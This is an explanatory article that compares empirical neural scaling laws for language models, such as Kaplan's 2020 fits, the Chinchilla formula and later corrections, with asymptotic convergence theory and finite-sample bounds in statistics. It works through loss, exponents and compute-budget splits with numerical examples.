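# Neural scaling laws and asymptotic theory: what each claims, and whether capability jumps follow from scale

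## Loss, scale and power laws

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers find these laws by training networks of different sizes, measuring the error of each one and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

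Neural scaling laws often take the form of a power law, as do older theorems in mathematical statistics about how fast an estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows without limit. People also describe scaling laws in terms borrowed from physics, as though a large enough network must go through a transition and gain new abilities. Whether scaling laws imply this depends on what the curves measure.

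### From probabilities to loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind most later work on the subject, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. To score the model, researchers run it on text kept out of training and record the probability it gave to the correct token at each position.

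The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model starts from "I" and gives the three remaining words these (invented) probabilities:

| Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
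| like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| chocolate | 0.025 | 3.689 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **2.303** |

The loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. Here it is 10, the same as for a model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every position. The loss would be about 10.8 nats for a model with no knowledge, which would spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens, and zero for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1. Papers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

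Because the loss is an average, quite different improvements can produce the same loss. If the probability of "chocolate" rises from 0.025 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the loss falls to 1.609 and the perplexity to 5. If all three probabilities double instead, the loss falls to the same value.

Loss also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose a vocabulary splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the second piece is almost certain to follow the first. The three logarithms above still add up to 6.908, but dividing by four tokens instead of three lowers the average to 1.727, even though the model predicts the sentence no better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts this among the obvious problems with loss as a measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), along with differences in datasets and training methods. Comparisons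 of loss are safest within one family of models, on the same test text and with the same tokeniser.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence comes from information theory. An ideal code uses a number of bits for each token equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so likely tokens take fewer bits and a lower loss means a shorter compressed file. With the probabilities in the table, the three words take about 10 bits in total, whereas encoding each by its number in a list of 50,257 would take about 47.

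The file cannot shrink to nothing, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could follow "I really like", and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. Fitted laws therefore often include a constant, the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. The rest of the loss is the reducible part.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Scale has three ingredients. The parameters, N in number, are the adjustable values inside the network. The training tokens, D in number, are the text it processes. Compute, C, is the count of arithmetic operations that training takes, and a simple approximation links the three:

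C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues get the factor of 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. This takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. The estimate leaves out the parameters that only convert tokens into numbers. It also leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but that part was small for the models in their study.

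An example in the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models can be used to check the estimate of 6 operations per parameter per training token. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 by 3.8 billion by 3.3 trillion gives the same figure.

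If a run goes over its data more than once, D in this formula has to include the tokens from every pass. The standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' study processed about 131 billion tokens from a dataset of about 23 billion, so it went through the same text nearly six times.

### Power laws and their exponents

A power law says that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor, wherever one starts. For loss and compute it reads

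reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

where A is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(reducible loss) = log A − α × log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Hence the familiar picture: with both axes logarithmic, so that each step along an axis is a multiplication by ten, a power law is a straight line, and the exponent is the size of its slope.

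Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute. At that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying compute by a factor k for which k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k is 2²⁰, or about a million. Halving it again takes another factor of about a million.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much scale must increase to halve the loss. The required factor is about 104,000 at an exponent of 0.06 and 1,024 at 0.10, and it would be four at 0.5.

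The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted has no constant for irreducible loss, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, although they add that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Suppose instead that half of a loss of 3.0 nats is irreducible. A million times more compute then halves only the other 1.5 nats, which brings the total down to 2.25, whereas the formula without a constant would give 1.5. On log-log axes, the total loss gradually bends towards the horizontal, and it forms a straight line only after one subtracts the constant.

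### Rising costs on a logarithmic axis

*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research organisation Forethought, shows how much a chart's axes contribute to the impression that a straight line means steady progress. In the compute chart from the 2020 paper, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million. The horizontal axis covers many powers of ten and the vertical axis about half of one, but the chart stretches both to run the line from corner to corner. The line's steepness on the page is therefore uninformative, and readers have to check the numbers on the axes. Ord also calculates that if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast.

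By Ord's figures, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so compute grew roughly 70-fold with each model. Ord cites estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year, a pace at which a millionfold increase takes ten years. Better algorithms were also cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, the two trends would deliver the equivalent of a millionfold increase in five or six years. But in Ord's account, better algorithms lower the constant in front of the power law and leave its exponent unchanged, so the next halving of the loss still requires the same multiple of compute.

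Lu (2026) points out in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that scaling laws measure compute in logical operations and do not specify the physical resources those operations require. Because returns diminish, further scaling places a growing demand on those resources, which developers can meet only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep becoming more efficient.

How small the improvement from scaling looks depends partly on the unit. A millionfold increase in compute that halves loss from 6 to 3 also cuts perplexity from about 403 to about 20, a twentyfold improvement. Neither unit measures usefulness, and Ord accepts that a model's practical and financial value may grow much faster than its technical scores.

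Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) discusses a common kind of chart that plots test results on an ordinary vertical axis against a logarithmic horizontal one. When OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, its charts showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. On such a chart, each further percentage point requires multiplying the compute. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the line becomes an S-curve over a wide enough range, nearly straight between roughly 20 and 80 per cent. The logarithmic axis also makes large differences in compute look modest. On a chart of puzzle-solving scores, the most expensive version of o1's successor, o3, appeared only a little to the right of the cheapest o1, though it used more than a thousand times as much compute.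 That version of o3 cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3.

None of this means that a scaling law has broken down. A short blog note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, distinguishes diminishing returns, which all these laws predict, from results worse than the known power law predicts, which would be surprising. News coverage tends to miss this distinction. A law can also still hold after it has become too expensive to keep scaling. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord says he is broadly neutral on whether the pretraining laws will hold, but expects the strategy of simply adding more processors to falter.

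Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 complicate that forecast but don't settle whether it is right. Don't Worry About the Vase reads the chart as showing that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell markedly from GPT-5.3 onwards. But the chart plots loss against date, and nobody can read an exponent off it without a plot of loss against training operations, which Raschka would like to see.

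### What the loss leaves out

This loss is measured in pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for successful outputs, such as correct solutions or working code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. (This is the same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic.) Models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists GPT-4o and o1 with the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and capability index scores of 127 and 142.5.

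A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. The test sets the score's floor and ceiling, so the score need not rise steadily as the loss falls. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25 per cent, the newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4 for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3 and 86.4 for GPT-4. Scores then levelled off a little above 90, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. On some tests, scores stay near the floor for small models and rise steeply for larger ones, a pattern that researchers named emergent abilities in 2022.

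Convergence theorems and scaling laws both describe an error that shrinks as a power of some quantity. A convergence theorem is a proved statement about a limit, whereas a scaling law is a line through measurements of finite models, so it is unclear whether the two are the same kind of claim. A second question is whether a smooth fall in loss as scale grows implies that abilities will arrive in jumps.

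## What an asymptotic convergence result claims

An asymptotic result is a theorem about how an estimator behaves as the number of observations, n, tends to infinity. An estimator is a rule that turns observations into a guess about an unknown quantity. For example, the share of heads in n tosses of a coin is an estimate of θ, the probability that the coin lands heads. Most asymptotic theorems concern consistency, a rate of convergence, asymptotic normality or a minimax rate.

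### Consistency, rates and normality

An estimator θ̂ₙ is consistent if, for every possible true value θ and every tolerance ε > 0,

P(|θ̂ₙ − θ| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞

For any tolerance and any small probability of failure, there is a sample size beyond which the chance that the estimate misses by more than the tolerance is below that probability. The theorem does not give this sample size, which may differ from one value of θ to another.

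A rate of convergence describes how fast the error shrinks. An error converges at rate n^(−r) if there are a constant C and a starting size n₀ such that

error ≤ C × n^(−r) for every n ≥ n₀

The theorem often gives a value for r but not for C or n₀. The value of r depends on how error is measured, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. For the coin, the expected squared error is exactly θ(1 − θ)/n, so r is 1. The typical size of the error is the square root of that, so r is 1/2.

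Asymptotic normality describes the distribution of the errors. If one magnifies them by √n, they settle into a bell curve:

√n × (θ̂ₙ − θ) → N(0, 1/I(θ))

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. For each fixed θ, the probability that the magnified error falls in any given interval approaches the bell curve's probability for that interval. The usual estimator in such theorems is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. *In Memory of Lucien Le Cam* (Wellner, 2001) gives the conditions from a theorem that goes back to Le Cam. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters, the true value must not lie on the edge of the allowed range, the Fisher information must not vanish in any direction, and the estimator must already be consistent.

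A minimax rate belongs to a problem, not to a single estimator. It is the rate at which the best estimator's worst-case error shrinks:

min over estimators of (max over possible truths of the expected error) ≈ n^(−r)

Zhu (2021) explains in *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* that proving a worst-case convergence rate of n^(−r) takes two steps. The first is to show that every estimator has an error of at least some constant times n^(−r) for at least one possible truth. The second is to find an estimator whose error stays below another constant times n^(−r) for every possible truth. The truth that produces the largest error can change with the estimator and with n.

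### The parametric rate

A parametric model has a fixed number k of adjustable values, however much data arrives. Suppose that some setting of those values gives the true probabilities, and that a statistician fits the model by maximum likelihood. The expected loss on new data then exceeds the best possible loss by about

k / (2n)

nats per example. This follows from asymptotic normality. Near the best setting, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the excess is half the squared distance from the bottom, in units that the Fisher information sets. In those units the estimate misses by an average squared distance of 1/n in each of k directions, and half of k/n is k/(2n).

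Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, proved that for a model with k parameters trained on n examples, the loss on new data approaches H₀ from above, as H₀ + k/(2n), while the training loss approaches it from below, as H₀ − k/(2n). H₀ is the irreducible loss, equal to the entropy of the true distribution. With 1,000 parameters and a million examples, the loss on new data exceeds H₀ by 0.0005 nats. Doubling the data halves this excess, so the scaling exponent is 1.

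*Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) separates a statistical risk, which shrinks as 1/n, from a misspecification risk, which more data cannot remove. Misspecification risk arises when no setting of the model gives the true probabilities. A learning curve that levels off may therefore reflect the limits of the model as well as the unpredictability of the data.

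Neural networks violate one of the conditions. For instance, if a unit's output has a weight of zero, changing the weights on its inputs doesn't affect the network's predictions, so the Fisher information is zero in those directions. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls such models singular, which is the standard term. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives Sumio Watanabe's corresponding result for Bayesian learning, which averages over parameter settings according to how well they explain the data. The leading term of the excess loss is λ/n, where λ is at most k/2 and depends on the true distribution. A singular model can therefore learn from far fewer examples than its parameter count suggests, but the exponent is still 1.

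### The rate for smooth functions

Often nobody can write down a formula with k unknowns that contains the truth. A weaker assumption is that the target is a smooth function of d inputs, with roughly s derivatives of bounded size. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, recounts Charles Stone's 1982 result that the minimax rate for the expected squared error is then

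n^(−2s/(2s+d))

A simple method shows where the formula comes from. It cuts the space of inputs into cubes of side h and fits a small polynomial in each. The polynomial misses the function by about h^s, which contributes h^(2s) to the squared error. Each cube holds about n × h^d examples, so noise contributes about 1/(n × h^d). Smaller cubes reduce the first contribution and increase the second. The two balance when h is n^(−1/(2s+d)), and each then equals Stone's rate. Stone also proved that no method has a better worst-case rate.

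The number of inputs matters a great deal. The last three rows below assume two derivatives:

| Problem | Exponent | Factor of data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| k parameters, log loss | 1 | 2 |
| Smooth function, 1 input | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| Smooth function, 10 inputs | 0.29 | 11 |
| Smooth function, 100 inputs | 0.038 | 67 million |

This is the curse of dimensionality. The last exponent is close to those that Kaplan and colleagues measured, and some derivations of scaling laws build on this similarity.

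Because Stone's rate is optimal, Kohler notes, getting a faster one requires assuming more structure. One could assume, for example, that the function is a composition of simpler ones. If a function of 100 inputs consists of pieces that each take two inputs and have two derivatives, a result by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber gives suitable neural networks an exponent of about 0.67, up to a logarithmic factor. But that result concerns networks that fit the data as well as possible, which nobody knows how to find in practice. Kohler's theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps that developers use. With a special architecture and suitable settings, these networks come arbitrarily close to Stone's exponent, even though they have more weights than examples.

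### What a limit leaves open

Le Cam wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes the remark and illustrates it with an absurd estimator that returns 42 until the sample reaches 10¹⁰ observations, and the maximum likelihood estimate from then on. This estimator has the same asymptotic properties as maximum likelihood.

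Rates can mislead in less absurd cases too. Suppose method A has an error of 100/n and method B an error of 1/√n:

| n | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A has the better rate, but B has the lower error at every sample size below n = 10,000, where the curves cross. Someone with 1,000 examples who chose A for its rate would get three times B's error.

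This happens with real methods. Zhu cites simulations by Steve Marron that compared two ways of estimating a probability density from a sample. The simpler one had the smaller error between 70 and 10,000 observations, and the one designed to exploit more smoothness was clearly better only beyond about 10,000. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews a comparison of logistic regression, a simple classifier, with decision trees, which are more flexible. The two learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the trees better at large sample sizes.

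Zhu also calculates how large a sample must be for Stone's rate to apply to functions of one input. If the function has s derivatives, all bounded by the same constant, the sample must exceed s^(2s+1) observations. This threshold is 32 for two derivatives, 262,144 for four and about 49 million for five. In smaller, pre-asymptotic samples, the best achievable error shrinks according to a different formula and is larger than Stone's rate predicts. Estimates from these samples can also be more accurate if they exploit less smoothness than the function has. With 10,000 observations of a function with five derivatives, the best number to use under Zhu's formula is about two.

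### Choosing a sequence, or doing without one

Geyer argues that asymptotic theory works when the log likelihood is close to quadratic, with nearly constant curvature. The log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data, as a function of the parameters. When it has this shape, the maximum likelihood estimate is close to normally distributed. This is a claim about one model and one dataset. The observations need not be independent, and nothing has to go to infinity. Geyer's example of data that cannot grow without limit is a dataset on Minnesota's school districts.

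A statistician can check the approximation by simulation. In a parametric bootstrap, they fit the model, generate many artificial datasets from it, refit the model to each, and compare the spread of the estimates with the spread the theory predicts. Geyer did this for a genetic model of related individuals. With 500 individuals, the standard approximation was biased and the bootstrap was needed to correct the bias. With 2,000, the bias was gone and the bootstrap could not improve on the theory. Geyer concedes that the justification of the bootstrap is itself asymptotic, and calls both methods heuristics without guarantees.

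The statistician Thomas Lumley keeps the infinite sequence but points out that somebody has to choose it, because a real dataset has one size and could belong to many sequences. In *Nine and sixty ways*, he considers a clinical trial with 1,000 patients in which the treatment cuts a risk to 0.7 times its usual level, and which has a 90 per cent chance of detecting that effect. In one sequence, the effect stays the same as the trials grow, so detection approaches certainty. In another, the effect shrinks as the trials grow, so that the chance of detection stays at 90 per cent. Lumley considers both legitimate but finds the second more useful, because real trials are barely large enough to detect their effects, and the first sequence ignores this.

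The choice of sequence sometimes makes no difference. *Which infinite sequence?* discusses studies with a main sample and a smaller validation sample, where theorists often assume that the ratio of the two sample sizes converges to a constant. Lumley shows that this assumption usually loses no generality, because any sequence with a bounded ratio contains a subsequence in which the ratio converges. The choice can matter if the ratio itself carries information, as the number of babies per delivery does in birth data.

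The formula k/(2n) assumes that the number of parameters, k, stays fixed while the number of training examples, n, grows. Developers of language models usually increase both. If k grows in proportion to n, k/(2n) stays constant, and the proof behind the formula no longer applies. Theorists then need a different limit, the proportional limit, in which parameters and examples grow together.

In *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, Clifton (2019) suggests treating an asymptotic framework as a model of what happens in finite samples. Like any scientific model, it leaves out details that its users hope are unimportant, but those details can turn out to matter.

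### Pointwise, uniform and universal rates

As a warning, Clifton gives the example of the superefficient estimator, which looks better in the limit than it is at any given sample size. Joseph Hodges's classic version estimates an average from n measurements with a standard deviation of 1. It returns the sample mean, or zero if the sample mean is within n^(−1/4) of zero. As n grows, it eventually matches the sample mean for any fixed true value other than zero, and it does better at zero. But with 10,000 measurements and a true value of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.1, so the estimator almost always returns zero. Its squared error is then 0.0025, which is 25 times the sample mean's average squared error. More data would fix this at 0.05, but the estimator would still do worse than the sample mean at some values closer to zero.

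The guarantee for Hodges' rule is pointwise, meaning that the constant in it can depend on the truth. A uniform guarantee requires one constant that works for every possible truth. The two kinds of guarantee can also have different rates. Suppose a kind of input turns up with probability ε, and a learner gets it wrong until it has appeared once in training. The expected error after n examples is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially for any fixed ε. But the worst ε for a given n is about 1/n, where the error is about 0.37/n, so a bound that holds for every ε can't fall faster than 1/n.

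Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out what happens if one asks for the individual curves. They study classifiers, rules that assign each input one of two labels, and assume that the class under consideration contains rules with error as close to zero as one likes. A class is universally learnable at rate R if some learning algorithm exists such that, for every data distribution the assumption allows, there are constants C and c with

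expected error ≤ C × R(c × n) for all n

The constants may depend on the distribution. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes, the best such rate is always one of three:

- **Exponential.** Any finite class with at least three rules is an example. If every imperfect rule has an error of at least ε, the chance that one of them fits all n training examples is at most the number of rules times (1 − ε)ⁿ.
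- **Linear, meaning 1/n.** An example is the class of cut-off rules, which label a number 1 if it is at least t and 0 otherwise.
- **Arbitrarily slow.** For the class of all measurable functions, a learner exists whose error always goes to zero. But for any learner and any rate, however slow, some distribution keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

A bound that shrinks exponentially can still take many examples to become small. With 1,000 rules and an ε of 0.01, the bound in the first case falls below 1 only after 688 examples. With an ε of 0.0001, it takes about 69,000.

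In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) removed the assumption that the class contains near-perfect rules and measured how far the error exceeds the best rule's. This excess error can then shrink at one of four rates: exponential, nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow.

Neither list contains a rate like n^(−0.05), but this does not conflict with the exponents that researchers measure in neural networks. The lists classify the best guarantee for a whole class of rules, and one algorithm on one data source can still follow a slow power law for as long as anyone observes it.

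### Finite-sample bounds

Theorists have a good reply to Le Cam's remark, which is that many of their results do hold at a given n. The central limit theorem is a pure limit statement: the distribution of a standardised average approaches a bell curve. The Berry–Esseen theorem adds a bound on the distance. At every n, the bell curve's value for the probability that the average falls below any given point is off by at most

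0.48 × ρ / √n

where ρ is the average cubed distance of an observation from its mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For a fair coin ρ is 1, so after 100 tosses the error is at most 0.048. For an event with a probability of 0.001, ρ is about 32 and the bound at n = 100 is about 1.5, which is useless, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

A different bound, proved by Le Cam himself, works well for the rare event. It appears in Wellner's list of Le Cam's theorems and compares the number of rare events with a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for such counts. The error for any statement about the count is at most the sum of the squared probabilities, which here is 100 × 0.001², or 0.0001.

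In learning theory, the best-known finite-sample bounds come from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules, which label numbers 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, have VC dimension 1 because no such rule can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Bousquet and colleagues note that if a class contains near-perfect rules, the best achievable worst-case error for every number of examples n is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of 1 and the VC dimension divided by n. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights and layers. Once the VC dimension exceeds the number of examples, the formula gives no useful guarantee.

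A simpler bound makes the numbers easy to see. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, start from a textbook result for m independent examples. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ √((L + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where L is the length of the trained model's description, in nats, in a code chosen before anyone saw the data. Take a network with a million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, and 60,000 training examples. L is about 11 million, and the right-hand side is 9.6, an error rate of 960 per cent. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports that standard bounds for deep networks often exceed 100 per cent in this way.

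Much of the looseness arises because the bound has to hold for every data distribution and every network that the code can describe, including networks that have merely memorised their training examples. As Viering and Loog point out, the error on one fixed distribution can fall much faster than a worst-case bound. The parameter count also overstates how much information a trained network contains. For text, m has to count whole documents because neighbouring tokens are not independent. According to Finzi and colleagues, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Compressing a model more than a hundredfold makes an informative bound possible but severely degrades the model's performance.

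Finzi and colleagues do better by bounding the error token by token, given the preceding text. In their typical case, with a vocabulary of 50,000, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative. The bound also tightens as models grow. But the gap researchers observe is tiny compared with the rest of the loss, so 1.8 nats is a large overestimate.

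*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for the smallest GPT-2, against 15.62 for random guessing. The bound is barely informative, since it guarantees only a perplexity of at most about 29,000 in a vocabulary of about 50,000. With less calibration data, it rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

Some of the guarantees don't apply to the model that people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that an earlier bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 covered a version with its parameters rounded to 2 bits, and need not hold for the original. The bound by Finzi and colleagues likewise covers a copy with rounded parameters and slightly smoothed predictions. It limits only the gap between training loss and test loss, and Finzi and colleagues leave open why training loss falls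 with scale the way it does.

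## What an empirical scaling law claims

Researchers predict training loss by training models of many sizes and fitting a curve to the results. A bound on the gap between training loss and test loss does not predict it. Most later work starts from the curves in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues and in DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Later researchers have corrected both papers.

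### The 2020 fits

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate law for each ingredient of scale, for cases where the other ingredients do not hold the model back:

| Limiting ingredient | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling it |
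|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5.1% lower loss |
| Tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6.4% lower loss |
| Compute | (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3.4% lower loss |

The large number in each formula is the scale at which the loss would be 1 nat, far beyond any scale in the study. Kaplan and colleagues warn that these numbers depend on the vocabulary and the tokeniser and so have no fundamental meaning.

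Some of the regularity came from decisions about what to count. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, because models of different depths then fell on a single line. It also left one-layer networks out of the fits because going from one layer to two made a visible bump in the compute curve. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

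### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. They counted embedding parameters, and they fitted one formula to size and data together:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

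The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The term with N is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. N^0.34 is then about 4,870 and D^0.28 about 2,520. The table compares the result with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens:

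| Part of the predicted loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| **Total** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

Compared with Gopher's, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.03 nats higher because the model is smaller and 0.09 nats lower because it was trained on more text. The net difference of 0.06 nats looks tiny, partly because the irreducible constant makes up 87 per cent of Chinchilla's predicted loss. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam, against Gopher's 60.0, and needed less compute to run.

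### Splitting a compute budget

The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget between parameters and tokens. Write the two reducible terms as A/N^α and B/D^β. Since C = 6ND, raising N by 1 per cent at fixed compute means cutting D by about 1 per cent. The size term then falls by about α per cent and the data term rises by about β per cent. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

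Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

So whichever of N and D has the term that shrinks more slowly should grow faster. With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponents, N should grow as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54.

They also estimated the split in two ways that do not use the formula. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, which gave N an exponent of 0.50. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. All three estimates imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The paper led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

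Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.73 for N, which leaves 0.27 for D. The two recommendations diverge quickly:

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Chinchilla: parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Developers followed the 2020 advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on about half a token per parameter.

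The textbook chapter on scaling in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes an apparent contradiction in the 2020 advice, which was to spend most of the budget on parameters even though the exponent for data, 0.095, is larger than the one for parameters, 0.076. The derivation above explains part of this, because if the data term shrinks faster, data needs to grow less than parameters. But putting 0.076 and 0.095 into the derivation gives N an exponent of only 0.56. The rest of the difference arises because the exponent of 0.095 describes models that went over a limited dataset until they stopped improving. To divide a budget, Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, in which the loss from too little training falls with the number of training steps, with an exponent of 0.76. If every step processes the same amount of text, the derivation then gives N an exponent of roughly 0.76/(0.076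 + 0.76), or 0.91. They measured 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for the amount of text per step.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments training makes to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. In the 2020 study, it declined over about 131 billion tokens, even when the evaluation concerned shorter training. The loss early in such a run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, so short training looks worse than it is.

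This turned out to explain very little of the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 set-up and then changed one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. Their models had 5 million to 901 million parameters. On their main dataset, the exponent for N moved as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent for N |
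|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings to each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models and 90 per cent for the smallest, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

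Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study, it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Small models with small budgets should have finished training before warmup ended, so they had to train on too many tokens. Larger budgets did not have this problem, so the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly with compute.

The remaining gap came largely from the batch size, the amount of text processed between two adjustments to the model. At half a million tokens per batch, the smallest models got only a few hundred adjustments. Once Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting to each model size, they recovered Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent without lowering the learning rate during training. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, their fit gave a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

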